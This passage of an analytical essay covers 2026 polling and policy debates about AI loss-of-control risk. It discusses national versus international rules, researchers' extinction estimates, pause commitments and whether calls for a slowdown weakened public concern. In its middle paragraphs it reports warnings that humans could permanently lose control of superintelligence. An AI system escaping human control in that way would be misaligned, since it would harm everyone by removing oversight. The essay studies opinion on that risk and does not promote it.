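The preference for safety appeared in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China. It was weaker among people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs. That fits the idea that people who expect to gain from AI worry less about it, but the comparison was exploratory, and such people differ from others in many ways.

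In the seven-country experiment, American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, coordination with allies on standards got 55% support, the lowest of the measures it compared by party. These results are a problem for "Pacing the Frontier", which depends on an international effort. The experiment, however, covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might think differently about who should control the training of frontier models.

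### Whether warnings of lost control lost ground

In October 2025 Axios reported that people who warn of AI catastrophe had lost their foothold in Washington. A year later they had regained it. The president had signed a document about monitoring the alignment of AI models, the largest developers were calling for rules on when to stop, and a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress. None of this had forced a company to slow down.

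The warnings also became blunter. In September Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment.

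Many people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. They inferred the motive from the source, but talk of extinction would be a strange way to attract investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list even remote dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Coxon's accusation is harder to dismiss as marketing because it was aimed at the company Coxon had just left.

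The order of events suggests that evidence did more than remedies to change opinion. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism two months after it revealed what Mythos could do. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, and OpenAI's first pause came within the following three weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had felt the attack "viscerally", and afterwards began to talk about pacing development. The accord followed further incidents at three of the companies that signed it.

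The September warnings explain less of the change, because most of the companies had already changed position by then. The warnings probably did more to spread the argument beyond the industry. Even there, the evidence that events made the difference is incomplete. In June, before the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's resignation, the AI Policy Institute had already found 84% agreement about losing control of AI. Voters may have been worried for some time without politicians noticing, or Mythos may have worried them in April. No pollster asked the same question before and after these events, so we can't say how much public opinion changed.

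Solution aversion could still have reduced the effect of the evidence. Perhaps even more people would have accepted the danger if Sanders had never proposed a ban, or if Anthropic had not been so closely associated with slowing down. An effect of about 5 percentage points, the size that seems likely on climate change, would be too small to notice next to changes this large. But the events of 2026 do count against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which an open call for a slowdown is enough to make people attached to the industry stop believing in the danger, since over 1,200 such people signed a warning about it.

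The drawbacks of the remedy mattered more when governments decided what to do. Trump and Burnham each responded to warnings that people could lose control of AI with commitments that companies could accept without slowing development, and OpenAI's own pauses were temporary. All three had reasons to avoid a harsher remedy, such as competition with China, investment and lost sales. Those reasons would apply regardless of how likely they thought a disaster was.
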